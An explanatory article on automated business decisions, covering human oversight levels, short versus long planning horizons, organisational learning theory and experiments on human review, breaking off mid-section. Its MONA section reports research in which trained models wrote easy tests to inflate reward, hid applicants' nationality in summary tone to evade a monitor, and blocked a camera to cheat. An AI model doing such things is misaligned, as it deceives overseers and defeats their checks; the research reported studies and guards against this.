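# Letting automated systems make business decisions: human oversight, accountability and short-term optimisation

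## Business decisions, degrees of human involvement and planning horizons

Automated decision-making in business is the use of software to choose a commercial action and carry it out, such as setting a price, ordering stock, ranking job applicants or, more rarely, picking a strategy. Companies have long let software reorder stock, but more recently they have handed over a wider range of decisions and let the software take more steps before anyone checks. The subject covers how closely a person has to watch the software, what that person can actually prevent, and the period over which decisions are judged. The period matters because software picks whatever scores best on some measure over a given time, and a choice that looks good over a day can look bad over a year.

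### Operational and strategic decisions

A shop's daily bread order is an operational decision, meaning a frequent, mostly reversible choice with quick feedback. *Adaptive Data Fusion for Multi-task Non-smooth Optimization* (2022) uses records from a chain of 35 bakeries in which each store orders every evening from a central factory, receives the goods the next morning and throws away whatever is left at closing time. A manager who orders forty loaves too many loses little money, sees the waste the next day and can order fewer that same evening.

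A strategic decision is a rare commitment that is hard to reverse and whose results come late. For example, a battery maker may have to choose between improving the lithium-ion cells it already sells and building a factory for solid-state cells. The factory takes years to build, and its equipment suits only one technology. The company will have spent the money before it can tell from the market which choice was right. It may face such a choice once in a decade, so it has almost no past decisions of its own from which software or a manager could learn.

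Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compared decisions to doors in a shareholder letter that the website Farnam Street quotes. He wrote that one-way doors call for slow and careful deliberation, but that most decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed. This distinction works less well for a long series of decisions than for single ones. In May 2026, the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn announced that its software would lower bread prices in the course of each day, with final discounts of up to 70% (Snoeck, 2026, *Albert Heijn reduces bakery waste using AI*). The chain can reverse each discount, but if enough customers learned to wait for the evening, it would have changed their habits without anyone deciding to, and no single price change would undo that.

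How much to delegate depends on more than reversibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams*, which draws on more than 20 case studies, recommends that managers consider how risky a decision is and whether it is closed, meaning that people know the relevant variables and rules in advance, or open, meaning that they don't. It recommends occasional supervision for closed, low-risk decisions and final human authority for open, high-risk ones. The bread order is close to the first type and the battery factory is close to the second. Many business decisions, including hiring, fall in between.

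### Rules, predictive models and agents

The software comes in three broad kinds. The oldest is the fixed rule, for example "order what we sold on this weekday last week, plus five loaves". A person wrote it and anyone can read it, but it goes wrong in cases its author did not think of.

A predictive model instead takes its pattern from past data. In *Data-driven inventory management under customer substitution* (2025), Müller, Huber and colleagues trained neural networks on sales from nine stores of a large German bakery chain. The networks set orders directly from inputs that included the calendar, the weather forecast, the store's surroundings and recent sales, without anyone specifying how, for example, rain affects demand for rye bread. Such models can beat experienced staff. *Making the Newsvendor Smart* (Seubert, Stein and colleagues, 2020) compared two of them with the human planners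 of a 40-outlet bakery chain and found cost savings of up to 30%.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. Definitions vary, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most include some independent planning, deciding and acting. In the bakery, an agent could read an email about Saturday's street market, look up sales from last year's market, raise the order and write to the factory to ask for an earlier van. An error at one step can affect later ones. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure at the first step leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little. A company can separately restrict what an agent may access or change and how freely it chooses its steps. According to IMDA, most agents in companies combine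 fixed rules with some freedom.

### Horizon, proxy measure and shift in conditions

The cheaper breads in Müller and colleagues' data include one that sells for €1.75, costs €0.60 and is worth nothing the next day. An unsold loaf therefore loses €0.60, and a missed sale loses €1.15 of margin. Let *p* be the chance that one more loaf finds a buyer. Leaving aside customers who switch to another bread, ordering that loaf pays on average if

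*p* × 1.15 > (1 − *p*) × 0.60, that is, if *p* > 0.60 / 1.75 ≈ 0.34.

The store should keep adding loaves until the chance of selling the last one has dropped to about 34%. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating *p* is hard. Retailers must place such orders for hundreds of products a day, and they hardly ever know the true pattern of demand, as Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019) point out in *A data-driven newsvendor problem*.

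The horizon of a decision is the period over which its results are counted, which is one day in the sum above. Suppose, with invented figures, that one disappointed customer in fifty never comes back, and that each of those would have brought in €200 of margin over the following year. A missed sale then costs €4 more, or €5.15 in all, and the threshold falls to 0.60 / 5.75, or about 10%, so the shop should order more bread. A system that leaves out the €4 practises short-horizon optimisation, which means choosing what scores best over a near period and ignoring later effects. Its daily figures would look fine even if the shop ran out of bread too often.

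A longer horizon is not always better, because the €200 and the one in fifty are guesses, and a bad guess about next year can do more damage than a sound calculation about tomorrow. But a longer horizon does give a reason to try an unfamiliar loaf for a month (exploration) when the familiar ones already make money (exploitation).

A proxy measure is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the real goal. A shop's till records sales, but its orders should follow demand, which sales understate once the bread has run out. In Müller and colleagues' bread data, a stock-out occurred in about 28% of sales hours. A model that treated those sales as demand would order too little, so the bread would run out sooner and the model would then train on even lower sales. Müller and colleagues corrected the figures by filling in the missing hours from days when the bread had lasted, and by subtracting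 purchases from customers who had wanted a different loaf. *Adaptive Data Fusion for Multi-task Non-smooth Optimization*, by contrast, treats sales as demand, on the grounds that the stores in its data usually keep plenty in stock. That seems reasonable for those stores, but it would have been a mistake for the German stores in the bread data.

A shift in conditions is a change in the market or environment that makes past data a poor guide. Müller and colleagues refitted their models every 14 days on the latest 110 weeks of data. If a large office next to one of the stores closed, at most two of those 110 weeks would come from after the closure at the first refit, and less than a quarter would after six months. Recent sales are among the inputs, so orders would start to fall sooner than those fractions suggest, but the modelled link between, say, a sunny Tuesday and the number of loaves would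 still mostly reflect sales from when the office was open. A manager who knows about the closure can halve the order the same evening.

### What a person can still prevent

Long before AI agents existed, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. Three degrees of automation cover most business decisions.

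Under prior approval, a person must agree before the system's decision takes effect. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), calls this "human-in-the-loop". The reviewer can stop any harm they recognise in the proposal before it reaches a customer, but not harm caused by what the system left out. For example, a recruiter who approves a shortlist never sees the good applicant whom the software has already rejected, so has no chance to learn that the filter is wrong.

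Monitoring means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (PDPC's "human-over-the-loop"). The watcher can't prevent the first wrong action, only later ones, and the damage depends on how fast the system acts and how long the watcher takes to notice. For example, if the software misprices 500 products and someone notices after twenty minutes, the shop has been selling at the wrong prices all that time.

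Under minimal oversight the system also acts by itself, but people look only at results or exceptions, so they can do little more than prevent a mistake from being repeated. PDPC's "human-out-of-the-loop" allows even less involvement, because no one can override the system, meaning replace its decision with another. PDPC's example is a web shop that recommends food products, where a bad suggestion does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy.

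*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) divides the range of human involvement differently, into five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent consults an approver only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, so some decisions need prior approval and others get looser oversight. The degree of oversight is therefore a property of each decision rather than of the system as a whole. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch, which count as monitoring if someone reads the logs while the agent is running and as minimal oversight otherwise.

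Labels can also hide differences in what people actually do. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) gave 244 consultants a complex business problem and access to GPT-4, an older AI model, then analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between the consultants and the model. All of the work was nominally "human-in-the-loop", but the researchers found three very different practices.

Oversight is only one way to combine a person with an algorithm. Puranam, who studies the design of organisations, sorts the possibilities by two questions, and summarises them in Quality Digest, a trade publication. Do the two specialise in different tasks or do the same one? And do they work in sequence or in parallel? For the bread order, the four combinations could look like this:

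- Different tasks, in sequence: the model forecasts demand and the manager turns the forecast into an order.
- Different tasks, in parallel: the model orders the everyday loaves while the manager orders the Easter bread.
- The same task, in sequence: the model sets the whole order, then the manager sets it again and has the last word. Prior approval is close to this.
- The same task, in parallel: each writes down a number without seeing the other's, and the shop takes the average.

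People tend to forget that the model's and the manager's figures can be averaged. If the model's figure is 80 loaves, the manager's is 100, and customers want 92, the average of 90 is closer than either. This works only when the two err in different directions, which is less likely if the manager has seen the model's figure first.

### Why speed and review conflict

Suppose an online shop's software proposes 10,000 price changes a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one against the cost, competitors' prices and recent sales. The reviews would take about 333 hours a day, so the shop would need about 42 people working on them full time, at eight hours a day each. Real volumes can be far larger. Albert Heijn makes daily sales predictions for more than 15 million combinations of store and product, according to an account Microsoft published. Checking each of those daily, at two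 minutes each, would take 62,500 people.

If reviewers spent ten seconds on each change, the shop would need only three or four of them, but they would barely have time to read the numbers. IMDA advises companies to track how long reviewers take and how often they reject or modify a decision, because very short times and very few rejections may indicate rubber-stamping. However, few rejections can also mean that the system rarely makes mistakes. If 99.9% of the proposed prices are right, a perfect reviewer rejects only ten a day.

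The other option is to review fewer decisions and choose which ones to review. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The method depends on sorting requests correctly, since no engineer can catch an error in the first group before it takes effect.

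### The case for autonomy and the case against

Speed and volume are the strongest arguments for letting the system act alone. Ross and Taylor, in *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, call the small choices about single customers or products "micro-decisions". Because a company can face millions of these a day, they want managers to set the rules and parameters behind them instead of making each one. PDPC accepts that prior approval is unfeasible in high-speed financial trading. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* contrasts many business decisions with instantaneous ones, which suggests that they can wait an hour. A company that cites speed ought to show that such a delay would harm it.

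Another argument for automating decisions is consistency. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists replicability among the main differences between human and algorithmic decisions. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same case, though an agent built on a language model may not.

On cost, Snoeck reports that Albert Heijn cut bread waste in its own stores by 815,000 kilograms in the second half of 2025, after introducing its forecasting software everywhere. But losses of bread and pastries across Dutch supermarkets fell from 7.7% of sales volume in 2018 to 5.3% in 2025, according to Wageningen University & Research, so part of Albert Heijn's reduction may reflect a wider trend.

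Advocates can also argue that automated decisions are free from office politics, because software has no bonus or favoured product to protect. However, the managers who choose the software's target and data do have such interests, so office politics may influence those choices instead.

The first concern about autonomy is that an automated system can repeat one error many times. A wrong parameter misprices every shop in a chain within hours, whereas a careless manager misprices only one. Autonomy also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. IMDA warns that agents diffuse accountability because the model's developer, the vendor and the company that uses the agent each control a part. The law imposes oversight duties on some decisions, but a company needs to know who is responsible for a bad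 order whether or not those duties apply.

The remaining objections, that automated systems neglect later effects and fail under new conditions, are the hardest to test because a trial has to run long enough, or through enough change, for either problem to appear. Müller and colleagues tested their models on 31 weeks of sales from a chain whose data had no noticeable trend. Their results are good evidence about bread sales when demand is steady, but very weak evidence about sudden changes, such as a nearby office closing. Spectacular failures have the opposite limitation because they come from exceptional weeks and leave out the ordinary ones, in which the same system may have done better than the staff it replaced.

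## Theory: when looking only a short way ahead pays, and when it fails

Organisation theorists explained short-sighted decisions long before companies trained software on their sales records. In their explanation, a decision-maker who learns from results will tend to favour familiar activities, because their results arrive sooner and are easier to interpret than those of new ones. This can happen even when the managers are sensible and the software works well.

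### Exploration and exploitation

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) examines how organisations choose between exploitation (using and refining what they know) and exploration (trying something new). The two compete for the same money and staff. A company that only explores pays for many experiments without getting good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate product or method.

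March argues that companies tend to favour exploitation over exploration. Exploitation brings more certain and quicker returns, so a company that repeats whatever has worked will put more into it. Practice then makes the company better at the familiar activity, which raises the return and makes the alternatives look worse. For example, a shop whose staff have had ten years' practice at taking telephone orders might sell less in its first month with a website, and conclude that websites don't work.

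March also simulated how an organisation learns, representing reality as a list of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty employees start with random beliefs about these facts, while the company's "code", meaning its procedures and official beliefs, starts neutral on every fact. In each period, employees adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moves towards the majority view among employees who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. If employees conform quickly, those final beliefs are less accurate, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it.

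March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. With a fixed staff, the code became more accurate for a while and then got worse, until it was no better than chance. But when each employee had a 10% chance per period of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few of them disagreed with the code in useful ways.

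This result depends on the strong assumptions that the code can somehow identify the better-informed employees and that the company does not hire people for agreeing with it. Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, whereas software that orders bread receives new sales figures every night, so it would detect a fall in demand but not a change in anything it doesn't record.

March adds that reliability can be a handicap in some markets. A company with one competitor is more likely to win if its average result is better, but as the number of competitors grows, its chance of finishing first depends increasingly on how widely its results vary. March expected extra data and analysis to improve reliability faster than average performance, which would help a company avoid coming last but could make it less likely to come first. That matters more to a drug company racing for a patent than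 to a bakery chain, which can do well in fourth place.

### The myopia of learning

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes how organisations that learn from experience overlook the long run, effects elsewhere, and failures. The argument starts from two habits that make learning possible. Organisations simplify, for example by letting the marketing and production departments experiment separately and ignore their effects on each other. They also specialise in what they do well. Both habits usually improve performance, but they leave a company less able to respond when conditions change. Ford became very efficient at making the Model T, then had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

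Quick adjustment at a lower level can also hide a problem from the people above. Levinthal and March describe a defence manufacturer that responds to cuts in the US military budget by selling the same weapons abroad, which relieves the pressure to consider making something else. Pricing software could have a similar effect. If it keeps finding the discount that clears the shelves, managers may be slow to notice that the product is going out of fashion.

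A competent organisation has few failures, so they are easy to overlook, and its records understate the risks, especially of rare events. Levinthal and March point out that nuclear safety engineers are likely to become overconfident because they almost never experience a disaster, while scientists are likely to underestimate their chances of a major discovery because they almost never make one.

Companies can also explore too much. Levinthal and March describe a "failure trap", in which a company keeps replacing one new idea with another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have practice with them. Since the company's expectations fall slowly, it gives up on each idea too early.

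### What a company stops learning when software decides

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) apply these ideas to software in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. People who do the same job develop different methods, partly by acting and then thinking about why something worked, whereas a machine-learning system relies on statistical analysis of data. If the system replaces the people, the company may have fewer methods to compare and may know less about causes and context, which would make its learning more short-sighted. They argue that this risk is greater in some circumstances than in others. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

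Balasubramanian's *In the News and Trending* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a company that receives 100 applications for a job. Software can pick five candidates in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent one who doesn't fit the pattern of past decisions. Several recruiters with different tastes would pick more varied candidates, and the company could later see whose choices had worked out. Using the software instead is like replacing the disagreeing employees in March's simulation with a single code.

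Jemielniak, a management scholar at Kozminski University in Warsaw, similarly argues that algorithmic systems replace meaningful goals with measurable targets, draw people's judgement towards the system's default, remove the details of individual cases and discourage organisations from questioning their own assumptions.

These arguments are weaker when people judge alike, as recruiters do when they have had the same training and copy each other's choices. Software can also be set to experiment. A company could have it invite a few randomly chosen applicants to interview, or try unusual prices on 1% of visits to a web shop, and it would keep better records of the results than most managers do. This works only when trials are cheap and frequent, which rules out decisions such as building a factory. Balasubramanian also notes that the research did not cover generative AI, which may be able to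 learn more of what people know.

### An investment with two ways to go wrong

An invented example separates two mistakes that are easy to confuse. A company's core product earns 10 a year. From year 5 it will earn only 4 a year if the market turns, which has probability *p*. If the company spends 2 a year in years 1 to 4, it will have a substitute that earns 9 a year from year 5. (Researchers have put a similar choice to AI models running a simulated battery company.)

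The company will sell whichever product earns more. The substitute is therefore worth nothing if the market holds, and 5 a year if it turns. If the company counts results over *H* years, where *H* is at least 4, its expected gain from investing is

5 × (*H* − 4) × *p* − 8.

The 8 is the total spending, and *H* − 4 is the number of years in which the substitute can pay off. Investing is worthwhile if *p* is above 1.6 / (*H* − 4). A system that maximises profit over five years will not invest even if the market is certain to turn, because it would get back only 5 of the 8 spent. The threshold for *p* falls to 0.8 at a horizon of six years, 0.4 at eight and 0.2 at twelve, although the market is the same in every case.

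That is the first mistake, and a longer horizon corrects it. However, the formula counts later money at full value, which favours investing. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, the threshold at eight years rises from 0.4 to about 0.59.

The second mistake is a bad estimate of *p*. Suppose *p* is really 0.4 and the horizon is twelve years, so that investing gains 8 on average. A system trained on data from calm years might put *p* at 0.01. It would then calculate an expected loss of 7.6 and would not invest. Extending its horizon to 50 years would only reduce the expected loss to 5.7, and it would invest only if the horizon were longer than 164 years.

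Even a careful company can arrive at such an estimate. If the chance of a turn is 0.4 in each four-year period, independently of the others, then 36% of companies with eight years of records (0.6 × 0.6) would have no turn in their data. They would need other sources of information, such as the history of other industries or a salesperson who has heard that a large customer is testing a rival technology. Managers who lived through the same calm years may make the same error in their own estimates. Levinthal and March point out that companies promote people who have succeeded, so senior managers have usually seen fewer failures than they should expect in future.

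Even with a long horizon and a correct *p*, investing at once may not be best. Suppose the company can wait until year 5 and start the same four-year programme only if the market has turned. By waiting, it saves the 8 if the market holds but loses 20 if the market turns, because it earns 4 instead of 9 for four years. A late start pays only if the horizon is at least ten years. With a horizon that long, investing early is better only if *p* is above 8/28, or about 0.29, and extending the horizon further does not lower that threshold.

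### When a biased person should keep the decision

If only an employee has the missing information, the company has a reason to leave the decision with that employee, even if their interests differ. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the best choice depends on how far the employee's preferences differ from the company's, how good the machine is, and how much effort the employee will make.

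Suppose a retail buyer must choose a new product. The chain would earn 100 from product A and 90 from product B. The buyer prefers B, perhaps because a friendly supplier makes it, and would personally benefit half as much from A as from B. The other products lose so much money that choosing blindly would be worse than choosing nothing. The buyer can find out which product is which, but this takes effort. A machine may also find out, at no extra cost, and it always recommends A. Whichever has the right to decide follows the other's advice if its own search fails.

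If the buyer decides, effort is worthwhile because it lets the buyer choose B instead of accepting the machine's A. If the machine decides, the buyer's effort matters only when the machine has found nothing, so the buyer puts in less. In both cases the buyer's effort falls as the machine improves. The table uses Athey and colleagues' formulas with these invented figures, measures effort as the buyer's chance of finding out, and assumes that the cost of effort rises with the square of that chance.

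| Machine's chance of finding out | Effort if buyer decides | Chain's profit | Effort if machine decides | Chain's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 75% | 80 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 86 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

The buyer should keep the decision until the machine succeeds about 87.5% of the time. A more biased buyer should lose it at a lower success rate. If product B earned the chain only 50, a machine that succeeded half the time should decide, since profit would be 62.5 under the machine and 50 under the buyer. The machine should decide, however hard the buyer works, whenever its success rate is at least as high as the profit from the buyer's favourite product divided by the best profit.

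The table also shows that a free, unbiased machine can reduce the chain's earnings. The chain earns 90 without one and at most 80 with one that works half the time, because the buyer stops being attentive. The size of this drop depends on the assumed cost of effort. Athey and colleagues show that a better machine always raises profit if the employee's interests are far enough from the company's, or if effort responds only weakly to the machine's quality. In other cases, a company may do better with a less reliable machine than it could have. It may even gain from what they call "antagonistic AI", a machine whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee then works harder to avoid them.

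Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, reports how Athey applies this to hiring. Suppose managers favour applicants who resemble them, and the company trains an unbiased system. If the managers keep the final say, they may read every application to make a case for their favourites, so they work hard but the bias remains. If the system can overrule them, the bias shrinks, but they are less motivated.

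The model covers a single decision and assumes that the employee knows how reliable the machine is. It leaves out bonuses and audits, which could also keep people attentive. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that people are lazy. It considers a biased person who has private information, and finds that the best algorithm may give that person a lot of information about one possible state of the world and less about the other. Giving such people as much information as possible and always leaving the decision to them can make some decisions worse.

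Formal authority may also give a manager little control in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished the right to decide from actual control. Actual control goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. Software that draws up the options and describes the trade-offs can gain much of that control, even if a manager still signs every decision. In the investment example, a manager who sees only five-year plans cannot approve the substitute.

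### The case for short horizons

Levinthal and March acknowledge that a company has to survive the near future before it can benefit from the distant one. If the company in the example needs 9 a year to pay its lenders, spending 2 out of 10 will bankrupt it before the substitute is ready. Competition can also reduce the return. If rivals copied the substitute and its earnings fell from 9 to 6, the substitute would add only 2 a year after a turn, and over an eight-year horizon the company would at best break even, however likely the turn. Levinthal and March note that a single company often does best by letting others explore and then imitating them, although nobody would innovate if every company did this.

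Forecast errors also accumulate. If each month's sales forecast builds on the last and adds a further 2% overstatement, the forecast will be about 27% too high after a year and about double the true figure after three. Short forecasts are easier to check than long ones, which a company can often test only after it has spent the money. Long experiments can measure some later effects directly, though rarely those of a one-off strategic decision.

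Safety is a further reason for AI agents to look only a short way ahead. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to high reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in *MONA*, a blog post about their research, that reward hacking is easier to detect and usually less harmful within a single step than across many. One action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and has a smaller effect on the world. An agent following a long plan can use the early steps to reach situations that no human evaluator has seen before.

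### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The method behind that post comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if the reward for it plus all the expected later rewards is high. MONA counts only two things:

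immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the action.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. Training does not reward the agent for setting up a trick that works several steps later, unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer.

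Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA model, trained with the same step-by-step rewards, got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

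In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored almost perfectly, and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

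The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. With a longer horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the difference using Google DeepMind's published results, which show a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% after ordinary training and 0% with MONA.

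All three settings are simple and were designed so that cheating would occur and be easy to see. The results show that a short training horizon can remove this kind of cheating, but not how often it would occur in a real pricing or purchasing system. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as code that simply lists the expected answer to each test. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

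MONA's main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Because of this drawback, and because the risks from AI systems were still limited in early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and proposed it mainly for much more capable ones.

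Good approval is also hard to produce. In the loan setting, when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality returned. In the grid, Heath replaced a perfect overseer with a simple model trained on examples. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original work used about a million, so the agent may have learned too little either to do the task well or to hack the reward.

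In the investment example, a MONA agent would not need a twelve-year horizon of its own. An overseer who believed *p* was 0.4 would expect the substitute to bring in 16 over those twelve years, and could credit the agent with 4 for each of the four yearly payments of 2, so the agent would learn to invest. An overseer who put *p* at 0.01 would credit it with only 0.1 a year, and the agent would learn to keep the money.

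## Experiments on whether human review improves a machine's decisions

A reviewer can change the outcome only by disagreeing with the system. For a yes-or-no decision, review therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of those disagreements. Researchers have tested whether people achieve this in laboratories and in companies that let managers override their software.

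### Laboratory experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to prior approval.

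Each result was converted to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that experiments using different scores could be compared. Combinations of people and machines did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

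A company that must keep a person in charge, for example because the law requires it, needs to know whether the AI improves that person's decisions, and on average it does. If the company is free to automate, it needs to know whether a person's involvement improves on the AI's decisions alone.

The answer to that depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

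| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. For example, people who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one also can't tell when the AI has made a mistake. This is a problem for companies, because they are most likely to automate a decision when the software is already better at it than their staff.

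The type of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 results, the gain on creating tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts which people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the choosing tasks both the person and the AI made the whole decision. Approving a price or rejecting an applicant is a choosing task. Drafting a plan to enter a new market is partly a creating task, but the final decision to enter is a choosing task.

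In these experiments, showing reviewers an explanation of the system's advice or its level of confidence made no significant difference, on average, to how well they did. Dividing the work between people and the system in advance looked more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, too few to tell whether it helps.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. Many of the participants were students or online workers doing tasks that researchers had chosen. The correct label for a photograph of a bird also stays the same from year to year, so experiments like these provide little evidence about how reviewers cope when conditions change.

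### When reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Automation bias can be rational for the reviewer. In the model by Athey and colleagues, an employee makes less effort as the machine improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a simpler model of the same problem and tested it on recruiters.

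A simplified example with invented figures shows how the model works. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the machine is right 80% of the time, and no application looks riskier than another, the recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. If it is right 92% of the time, the recruiter checks none and 8% of the decisions are wrong. The more accurate machine leaves the recruiter slightly better off (0.92 instead of 0.90) but the company worse off, because more of the final decisions are wrong.

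Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, along with instructions stating how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the table shows the results for the other 32. The figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for those without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

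| AI received | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI followed more of its advice and spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker AI, as the model predicts. However, recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in time seems to come from the weaker AI making people work harder rather than the better one making them lazy.

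The evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the weaker AI did better by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find this difference. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different percentages, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

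Collins points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters brought that down to 74% by wrongly overriding it too often. They would have done better if they had been less attentive. Even recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, though they had been told in their instructions that it was more than 99% accurate. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones did because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement, which seems to have helped them with the weaker AI.

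It is uncertain whether these results hold for the AI models of 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues' sample ends about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of its experiments can have used a modern language model. The HBS AI Institute, at Harvard Business School, has extended Dell'Acqua's findings to AI agents that write code and manage inboxes, but those findings come from recruiters who checked one recommendation at a time, and an agent's reviewer may have to follow dozens of steps. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have less to correct, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. If so, reviewing routine choices would lower accuracy more often than it did in the older experiments. Review could still help where people know something the model cannot find out.

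### Stock decisions in a chain of car parts shops

Managers often do know such things. Laboratory experiments usually remove this advantage by giving the person and the machine the same information, but field experiments keep it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a US retailer of replacement car parts whose software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular shops. The buyers who chose the stock could keep a product anyway, and the retailer wanted to know whether they were right to reject more than half of the software's recommendations.

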